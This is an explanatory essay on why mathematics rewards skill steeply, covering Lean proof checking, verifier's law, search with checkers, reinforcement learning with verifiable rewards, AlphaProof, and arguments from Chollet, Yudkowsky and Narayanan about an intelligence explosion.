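# Why mathematics and other formally checkable fields reward skill so steeply, and which practical problems are like them

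## What steep returns are, and how a proof is checked

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on. How much this would matter depends partly on how much more a smarter machine could achieve. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued, in an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), that extremely high IQs rarely bring matching achievement. If he is right, a much cleverer machine might accomplish only a little more than clever people already do, and an intelligence explosion would be less important than many fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed with Chollet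 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Mathematics looks like a counterexample to Chollet. A very able mathematician seems to achieve far more than a fairly able one, and AI systems have advanced faster in mathematics than almost anywhere else. People draw at least three lessons from this. Some think mathematics rewards skill so well because its answers are easy to check. Others think it is an exception, and that in most of life luck and opponents cancel out the advantage of being clever. Still others expect more fields to become like mathematics. Choosing between these views requires a definition of "rewards skill" and some idea of what checking a proof involves.

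### Returns to skill

Returns to skill are how much more someone achieves when their cognitive ability rises by a given amount. On a graph of achievement against ability, they are the slope of the curve. Returns are steep if a bit more ability brings much more achievement, and flat if it brings little. The slope can vary along the curve. In some job, going from average to good might raise achievement a lot, while going from good to brilliant adds nothing. Chollet's argument is about the highest levels of ability.

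In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked a related question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to make better minds. In one possible answer, the "fizzle", work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Each doubling of effort then adds the same small amount, and millions of copies of John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In another, the "explosion", returns stay high enough for improvements to keep producing further improvements. One argument for the explosion, which he calls "incredibly oversimplified", is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous step. Steep returns to skill don't require this feedback, since a brilliant topologist proves more theorems than others without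 becoming more brilliant by proving them.

It is also easy to confuse a steep slope with a skewed distribution of output, or with a high average. A toy model keeps them apart. Suppose that a person's output Y follows

log Y = a + b·z + s·e

where z is ability, in standard deviations above the mean, and e is luck, which is independent of ability and follows the same bell curve. The number b is the slope, s is the weight of luck, and a sets the general level of output in the field.

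Now take two fields with the same a. In one of them b = 0.8 and s = 0.6; in the other b = 0.28 and s = 0.96. The squares of b and s add up to 1 in both cases, so the two distributions of output are identical, and in both fields the person at the 99th percentile of output produces about ten times as much as the person in the middle. But one more standard deviation of ability multiplies typical output by 2.2 where b is 0.8, and by only 1.3 where b is 0.28. So a lopsided list of who proved the most theorems can't establish by itself that returns are steep. One also needs a measure of ability that doesn't come from the list. (Lottery winnings are extremely skewed, and skill has nothing to do with them.)

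A high average means that a is large, whatever the value of b. For example, handwashing prevents a lot of illness for clever and dull people alike.

Neither axis of the model has natural units. Counting theorems will produce a different curve for the same mathematicians than weighting them by importance, so comparisons of slope between fields are only rough.

### Five features

Five features of a task come up repeatedly in arguments about why mathematics rewards skill. One is an agreed standard of success, which exists for whether a key opens a door but not for which of two paintings is better. Another is easy checking. For example, a sudoku that took an hour to fill in can be checked in a minute. A task has a verification asymmetry if its solutions are much easier to check than to find. Whatever judges the solutions is a checker, whether a computer program, an experiment or a human referee.

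Noise is the part of a result that depends on chance. A careful gardener can still lose the tomatoes to hail, but chance doesn't change the total of a correctly added restaurant bill. It also matters whether there is an opponent, as there is when someone haggles over a used car with a dealer who may be getting better at haggling too. A jigsaw puzzle has no opponent. Results also accumulate in some kinds of work and not in others. Every later cook can use a recipe that one cook writes down, but a clean kitchen is dirty again by evening.

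Mathematics has all five features to an unusual degree, at least for correctness. A valid proof is valid for everyone, it stays valid, nobody is working to make the theorem false, and later proofs can build on it. The remaining feature, easy checking, needs the most explanation, because for most of the history of mathematics a hard proof took a lot of work to check.

### From axioms to an accepted proof

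A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Most of the recent ones are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 at Microsoft Research. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), he wanted to certify that software was free of bugs, and mathematicians adopted Lean later.

A proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and uses rules to get from some statements to others. A typical rule gives a proof of q from a proof of "p implies q" and a proof of p. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that now develops Lean, documents three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows picking an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related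 objects as equal. Users can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check that a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean FRO's *Axioms* gives an example in which a single false axiom is enough to prove that 2 = 5.

In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. So checking a proof is the same sort of operation as checking that a program doesn't put text where a number belongs. A proof of "p implies q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

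Here is a complete theorem, adapted from Lean FRO's *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. It states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (both : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have hp : p := both.left
  have hq : q := both.right
  And.intro hq hp
```

The top line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q. It also introduces a hypothesis labeled "both", which is a proof of p ∧ q (∧ means "and"). The conclusion, q ∧ p, comes just before the := sign, and everything after that sign has to be a proof of it. The line beginning "have hp" takes the left half of the hypothesis, which is a proof of p, and labels it hp. The next line does the same with the right half, which is a proof of q. In the last line, And.intro combines the proofs of q and p, in that order, into a proof of q ∧ p.

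If the author had written "And.intro hp hq" by mistake, the result would have been a proof of p ∧ q. That is a different type from the q ∧ p on the top line, so Lean would have reported an error, even though any human reader would have seen what the author meant.

Lean's kernel makes the final decision on a proof. It works out the type of the finished proof and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the one the author declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, explains why the kernel is small. Most long proofs use tactics, which are programs that search for the tedious steps, and tactics can be complicated and have bugs. But a tactic has to output a proof in the kernel's own plain language, and the kernel checks that output like any other proof. So a reader needs to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or a language model that produced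 the proof.

An author who doesn't yet know how to prove a step can write "sorry" in its place. If the third line above read "have hq : q := sorry", Lean would process the theorem and warn that it uses sorry. Sorry relies on a special axiom that can prove anything, so the theorem would have no more support than a bare assertion. Using sorry lets one person outline a long proof and others fill in the gaps. But a sorry can go unnoticed, because according to Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows blue check marks beside a proved theorem even if an earlier result it depends on contains one. The command "#print axioms" followed by the theorem's name reveals the gap by listing every axiom the proof relies on, directly or indirectly. The list is empty for the completed swap theorem.

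If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Programmers have written independent kernels, so a false proof that got past all of them would have to rely on a flaw they share. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they had in mind.

Once a proof is in this form, checking it takes very little time. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs independent checkers on a 112.1-million-line export of Lean's whole mathematical library, and the fastest takes 63 seconds. That time covers only the last step, when all the proofs are already in the kernel's language, but the library took hundreds of people years to write.

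### Mathlib and the cost of translation

Mathlib, the library Lean users began in 2017, makes formal results accumulate in practice. Someone proving a new theorem imports the definitions and theorems they need, and the new theorem can then be added to the library for others to use. In May 2025, *Formalising the Bruhat-Tits Tree* put Mathlib's size at roughly 100,000 definitions and 200,000 theorems. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, gives larger counts of 135,000 and 285,000, but notes that many of these are automatically generated. He also counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers. Mathlib needs human reviewers because the kernel can't check whether a definition is the one later users will want.

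Translating a human proof into Lean is the laborious part. One measure of that labor is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. N. G. de Bruijn, who ran Automath, an early project in computer-checked mathematics, had noticed that translation made a text longer by a factor of perhaps 10 or 20, and that this factor didn't grow as the book went on. Freek Wiedijk turned the remark into a definition in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, which compares compressed files so that long variable names and blank space don't count. His own measurements run from 0.44, for a page of number theory, to 8.8, for a page of topology, and many are close to 4. Wiedijk doesn't treat 4 as a universal value, because he suspects that people choose texts that suit their software.

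Later measurements vary in much the same way.

| Proof | Proof assistant | De Bruijn factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special case of the union-closed conjecture | Isabelle/HOL | below 1 |
| Sensitivity theorem | Lean | about 5.1 |
| Diagonal Ramsey theorem | Isabelle/HOL | 5.6 |

The sensitivity figure comes from a chat between Lean users (Carneiro and Chen, 2020) and is 5,931 compressed bytes divided by 1,159. The Ramsey figure is from *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025), which treats it as a sign of how hard the work was. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) attributes its very low factor to good automation and an existing formalisation of the background theory.

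Most of the work of formalizing a proof can be in formalizing the background results it relies on. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which builds Lean libraries from the literature on finite simple groups, compared the page counts of 46 sections with the lines of code each needed, including the relevant parts of Mathlib, and found a correlation of only 0.12. Two one-page sections needed 5,034 and 103,572 lines.

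The de Bruijn factor may be far higher in some subjects. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported factors of around 1,000 for recent formal proofs about Turing machines, where the bookkeeping is painful. That comment is unchecked, and language models helped to write the code. Another commenter thought that heavy use of AI affects the size of such code more than the subject does. The post itself notes that mathematicians no longer need to write Lean by hand, because AI can generate it. The de Bruijn factor, once a rough proxy for human labour, is therefore becoming a much poorer one.

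### Ordinary refereeing

Most mathematics is still checked by people. A journal editor sends a paper to one or more specialists, who read it as closely as their time allows and report whether they believe it. Research papers leave out steps that their intended readers can supply, so the referee has to reconstruct them, which can be slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no mathematician can personally verify everything their work depends on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. Even Peter Scholze, one of the most celebrated mathematicians alive, turned to the Lean community to check and clarify a complicated new proof of his. Sebastian Ullrich, who develops Lean with de Moura, contrasts students waiting perhaps a week to hear back about an exercise sheet with finding out immediately from Lean whether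 a proof works.

Human readers also miss things. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* drew on an earlier Lean proof by Bhavik Mehta, which helped to resolve errors and ambiguities in the human-written paper on the Ramsey theorem. The theorem stands despite the errors. One paper is weak evidence about refereeing in general, but a reader who already believes an argument can pass over slips like these, while a formal proof can't be completed until somebody repairs them.

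Referees still have to judge whether a paper is interesting, which Lean can't do. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited a journal, points out in the Simons Foundation's article that journals consider this as well as correctness. Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians have to decide whether a result like that is worth publishing.

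## The view that cheap, reliable checking makes returns steep

On one view, mathematics rewards skill so steeply because checking is easy and reliable. A solver with a good checker can be wrong thousands of times without much harm, and can build on whatever passes without worrying that it will turn out to be wrong. If the solver is an AI system, its developers can also use the checker's results to train it.

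### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that tasks which are "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". By verifiable he means five things:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
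2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The checker's verdict closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. It is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Proofs in Lean do well on the first four but badly on the fifth, because the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have the same defect, and he suggests averaging over many problems. A model that solves 300 of 1,000 problems then scores 0.3, and a better model scores higher.

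He believes the law holds because a neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments. It learns most when it can make many adjustments and each carries a lot of information, and the five conditions provide for both. He also says people can make a task more checkable by doing some work in advance. Someone who writes an answer key for a competition, or a thorough set of tests for a program, does the hard part of the checking once, and every later attempt takes almost no effort to check. This doesn't work for every task. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but it takes years to find out whether it is good for people.

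Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar list. He says an AI system can practice a task if it can start again from the beginning, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Wei's list doesn't include the ability to start again. A mathematician can return to the same theorem after a failed proof, but a surgeon can't restore a patient to the state before the operation, even if everyone agrees afterwards about how it went.

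Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. Almost all the tasks in the sample are therefore easy to check, which leaves few others to compare them with. His law is also about how easy it is to train AI, not about returns to skill. Connecting checking to steep returns requires looking at how a checker helps a solver.

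### Many attempts and one checker

Suppose that a solver's attempts at a problem are independent and that each succeeds with probability p. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. If a perfect checker picks out any success, the solver gets the problem right with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of being correct and a solver makes N = 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.3%. Without a checker, the solver would not know which of the 5,000 candidate proofs to publish, and choosing one at random would succeed 0.1% of the time.

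The effect on returns to skill appears if several solvers try the same problem, each ten times as likely to succeed per attempt as the one before.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 39.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 1% | almost 100% |

All four solvers nearly always fail on a single attempt, so an observer would hardly notice that one is a thousand times better than another. With 5,000 attempts and a checker, the third solver nearly always succeeds, while the first still nearly always fails. The checker therefore lets a difference in ability that was hard to see produce a large difference in results.

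But the fourth solver does no better than the third, except by finishing sooner. On any one problem, the checker makes returns steep over some range of ability and flat above it. Returns don't flatten this way across mathematics as a whole, because there are always harder problems on which the fourth solver would do better than the third. The formula also means that a solver can make up for being ten times worse by trying about ten times as often. A person with one career can rarely make that many attempts, but a computer often can.

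All this assumes that the checker is perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of 5,000 attempts with p = 0.001, about 5 will be right and 4,995 wrong. The checker will accept all 5 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right. For 99% of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

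A checker's usefulness depends on how many of the candidates it sees are correct. If mathematicians only submit papers they believe in, and 90% of those papers are correct, then a referee who catches 99% of the faulty ones will accept a set of papers that is about 99.9% correct. If the same referee checked the output of a blind search, where almost every candidate is wrong, most of the accepted results would be wrong. The harder the problem, the better the checker has to be, and this is a large part of the case for formal proof.

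### Long arguments

Search helps with a single hard step, but proofs have many steps. If an argument has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100). With 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 0.004%.

Now suppose that a checker examines each step as soon as the solver writes it, and that the solver redoes any step that fails. Each step takes 1/0.99 tries on average, so the 100 steps take about 101 tries. Checking therefore raises the chance that the finished argument is correct from 37% to 100%, and adds only about one try.

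The steps can come from different people. Adam Marblestone, who is on the board of Lean FRO, wrote in Asterisk that with a proof checker, mathematicians don't have to trust each other or even fully understand each other's work. He contrasts this with the Polymath Project, which Tim Gowers started in 2009 so that large groups could work on open problems together. It solved some important ones, but human moderators had to manage the project and check the contributions, which limited its size.

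Step-by-step checking removes most of the reward for being careful, which complicates the claim that checking makes returns steep. Without checks, a solver who improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step raises the chance of a correct 100-step argument from 37% to 90%. With them, the same improvement saves about one try in a hundred. Solvers still gain from finding steps that other people wouldn't have found, and they gain more reliably, because the checker catches errors in the rest of the argument. On this account, proof checkers like Lean help brilliant but sloppy mathematicians most.

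### Training on the checker's verdicts

A checker can also make the solver better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training in which a model makes many attempts and gets a reward for those that an automatic checker accepts. It usually starts from a base model, which is a language model that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The most common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out how it works:

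1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. **Score.** The checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm works out how far each attempt was above or below the group's average, using the formula A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r). A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
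4. **Update.** The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A become less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, that attempt gets A = 2.65, so a rare success influences the model more than a common one.

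If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every A is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

In mathematics the checker is often just a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, without examining the reasoning. This works surprisingly well. A 2025 Epoch AI essay describes how DeepSeek's R1 model learned to write long chains of useful reasoning although it was rewarded only for correct answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this phase of R1's training cost only about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions to train a base model. The essay contrasts mathematics with teaching a robot arm to load a dishwasher, where one attempt can take minutes and rewards arrive slowly. It gives a roughly 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be better than any human mathematician at proving or disproving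 arbitrary statements within 30 days.

The older way to train language models on rewards was to ask people which of two answers they preferred. These preferences are noisy, and much of the difficulty is working out what people really value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are often less noisy, but successes may be rare, so the main difficulty becomes finding a right answer at all. It adds that these rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

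### AlphaProof

Lean's kernel can check a proof, which an answer key can't do. In July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a system that learns to write Lean proofs, after it and a separate geometry program had together reached silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method that November in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof is a 2024 system, so its scores are old, but few other descriptions of this kind of training are as detailed.

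AlphaProof treats proving as a game for one player. The position is the list of facts known so far and goals still to prove, and a move is a Lean tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new position or an error. Every move loses one point, so short proofs score best. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, only the longest branch counts towards the score, which encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

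A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of a proof as input and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to explore a tree of possible proofs, mostly along the branches that look best.

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic that a human chose there. The network then needed many problems to practice on, because mathematics has no single starting position as chess does. People had written far too few in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

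Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. AlphaProof could still practice on a mistranslated problem by trying to prove or disprove it, though the error would matter a lot to a mathematician who wanted the original theorem.

During training, a program that DeepMind calls the matchmaker assigns problems and chooses at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. It favors problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It gives low priority to those that AlphaProof always or never solves, for much the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical results. After a failure, it allows a longer search next time. The network learns only from the successful proofs and disproofs. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of work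 by one of Google's AI chips), and this phase of training took about 80,000 more.

If AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, it can train on that problem specifically. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations and lemmas that might help. AlphaProof trains on these as before while continuing to attempt the original. Each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of this training. Finally, the ordinary Lean program checks the finished proof, and another command confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

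The olympiad also included an example of search with a checker. Some of the problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. A language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the remaining candidates.

Hubert and colleagues' results bear on returns to skill because the kernel stayed the same while the solver improved. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the trained system solved 27.9% with two minutes of search on one chip. With 360,000 times as much computation, an average of 500 TPU-days per problem spent on training with variants, it solved 56.1%, about twice as many. Better training made more of a difference than longer search. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search each, and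 earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more. This is decent evidence that returns are steep when checking is perfect, and it's stronger because the measure of ability, how long the network had trained, doesn't come from the list of solved problems.

It doesn't show that checking is the cause, though. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, even though the kernel checks all three equally well. The translator was also much worse at combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had poorer problems to practice on.

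### New ability or more reliable ability

The training can only reward what a model already produces, so it may not teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some others.

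A possible reply is that the base models were guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American competition that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers at up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on some easier problem sets, and the trained model did no better on Minerva.

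This reply isn't decisive, because Wen and colleagues mostly relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, with some checks by hand. Yue and colleagues had also worried about guessing, and had read solutions themselves. Of 25 very hard problems that the base model solved in a set of school mathematics, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, 5 out of 6 did. These samples are small, but they make it hard to explain the base models' successes after many attempts by luck alone.

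More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. They substituted its trained version's choice of next token only where the two models disagreed about the best one. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% on its own. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

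I don't think the number of tokens shows that the training adds very little. A strong chess player might agree with a weaker one about nearly every move and still win because of the two on which they differ. The result for 256 attempts is better evidence that the training adds little, since it suggests that the training discards some solutions the base model could have found.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of new ability. Sun and colleagues used puzzles about sorting robots with colored tapes, in a programming language they had invented so that no model could have seen solutions before. On one family of these puzzles, a small model failed in all 128 attempts. Training with a reward only for complete success did not help, as the GRPO formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped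 helping, and almost no program passed every test, so they switched back to the strict reward. For about 450 more training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly began using the key strategy, and it went on to solve nearly every puzzle.

So the training can do either, depending on how researchers set it up. These experiments all used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The dispute also matters less for returns to skill. Raising the chance of success per attempt from 0.001 to 0.1 makes no new problem solvable in principle, but it reduces the number of attempts needed for near-certain success from about 5,000 to about 50.

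### The factoring objection

Alperen Keleş, a programmer whose writing on verifiability Wei recommends, has pointed out that factoring is very hard even though the answer is trivial to check. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to it. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find primes with hundreds of digits from their product. Much of modern cryptography depends on this.

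Keleş's explanation is that you can't tell from a wrong answer how wrong it is. Dividing 8,051 by 82 leaves a remainder of 15, even though 82 is right next to the factor 83. Dividing it by 50, which isn't near a factor, leaves a remainder of only 1. In chess or programming, you can learn something by comparing two failed attempts. He suggests that AI is limited by whether progress can be verified, not only by whether the final answer can be.

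He goes a little too far in comparing the known methods to brute force. Mathematicians have found methods that are much faster than trying every divisor, though still too slow for the numbers used in cryptography. No one has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, either. But the objection doesn't depend on the known methods being brute force or on a fast one being impossible. People have been able to check factorizations quickly and with certainty for as long as they have been able to multiply, and this hasn't made factoring easy.

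Wei could answer that his law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but this defense depends on what "possible" means. If a task is possible whenever some finite procedure would find the answer, then factoring is possible, since trying every divisor works eventually, and the law looks false for any realistic future. If "possible" means that AI will one day solve the task, the law is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

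On a more useful, intermediate reading, a task is possible if a practical method for it exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Nobody can confidently apply the law to an open problem, because nobody knows whether such a method exists. The law is easier to apply to tasks that people already do well, since those are clearly possible. It predicts that AI will learn the checkable ones sooner, and because that prediction could turn out to be wrong, the law isn't empty on this reading.

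Wei's fifth condition gives him a better answer than the proviso does. Factoring fails that condition because there is no useful way to rank wrong answers. This answer makes the condition necessary, though, and his remedy of averaging over many problems won't always replace it. If two models fail on every large number, both average zero, even if one is slightly better.

### Getting a first success

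The same difficulty comes up in ordinary mathematical training. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 problems in a standard training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. The checker worked on the rest, but there were no correct answers to reward. In a simple experiment with one hard problem, the model often made no progress until it succeeded once by chance, after which it learned quickly.

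Qu and colleagues tried several ways to get that first success. Encouraging the model to make more random choices solved few extra problems. Mixing in easier problems didn't help either, because the training mostly improved the model's performance on those. Showing the model the beginning of a human solution and letting it finish did help. The model could then earn some rewards, and enough of what it learned carried over for it to solve about 10% more of the hard problems without the hint.

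Cai and colleagues got a similar result with a different kind of help. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could do and trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions before going back to the usual rewards. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points.

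In both experiments the help came from someone who could already solve the problem. That works for training, but an open problem has no known solution whose first steps can be given as help. AlphaProof can get around this by generating easier variants of an unproved theorem, which the kernel can also check. The variants help only if solving them teaches something about the original. For example, trial division works well for factoring small numbers but is hopelessly slow for large ones.

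Prior knowledge also matters. Epoch AI expected reasoning models to do best on tasks that are easy to check and well covered in the text the models learn from. Mathematics has centuries of written proofs, which give a model a fair chance of getting something right before the checker has rewarded it for anything. In a new field with an equally good checker but no such literature, a model would have a much lower chance of success at the start.

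## The view that mathematics is an exception

Sceptics can accept that checkers are useful and still doubt that mathematics is a good guide to anything else. They think mathematicians work in unusually favourable conditions. Most problems people care about, they argue, involve chance, missing facts and other people, so a cleverer person or machine soon reaches limits that more cleverness can't remove.

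### Chollet's two arguments

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argues that our surroundings hold us back more than our brains do. Yudkowsky's reply (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay passage by passage. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, Chollet writes, would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He adds that even now, people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable. He also claims that science advances steadily rather than accelerating, because the obstacles grow along with the knowledge. New researchers, for example, need longer training and work on narrower subjects.

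Yudkowsky thinks human geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible, because people differ so little. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. All humans fall within a short stretch of a graph of achievement against ability, and Chollet extends the slope of that stretch far beyond the data. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no primate would ever reach the Moon, since even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets.

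Yudkowsky also relies on AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. But someone who sees mathematics as an exception can count Go as another, because it has exact rules and no luck, and a computer can play millions of practice games against itself. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss, because they live in the same noisy world as people. Even so, much of our advantage over them comes from knowledge accumulated over many generations, and Chollet's essay is largely about how much that matters.

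In March 2026 Chollet posted a different argument, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet says intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Smith interprets this as a claim about how much information a mind can extract from its data.

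The argument then depends on how close people already are to the bound. A perfect mind would extract only a ninth more information than people do if they already extract 90% of what is available to them, but ten times as much if they extract 10%. Chollet says that smart humans aren't quite at the bound yet, but the posts Smith quotes contain no measurement. In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky had already called the mistake of treating any limit as a low one "bounded, therefore harmless", and gave the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still deadly.

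### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more precise reason why returns to skill might be flat. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in the critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that many important tasks have a high irreducible error. This is prediction error that no skill can remove, because the outcome is partly random or depends on things nobody has measured. They think trained people are already close to that limit in areas such as predicting elections, but that chess players are held back mainly by speed.

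The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, makes this limit easy to see. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

On the right, p(1 − p) is the irreducible error and (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, all of it irreducible error. Someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22, so the difference in skill changes the expected score by only 0.01.

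A finished proof is either valid or invalid, so the true chance that it is valid is 1 or 0, and the irreducible error is zero.

| Forecast | Expected score if the true chance is 0.7 | Expected score if the true chance is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Someone who has no idea and says 0.5 can improve by at most 0.04 on the noisy event, but by 0.25 on the proof. Improvements on the noisy event also shrink quickly. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.03, and from 0.6 to 0.7 only 0.01.

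An irreducible error of zero leaves a lot of room for skill to improve results, but it doesn't guarantee that skill can achieve those improvements, as factoring shows.

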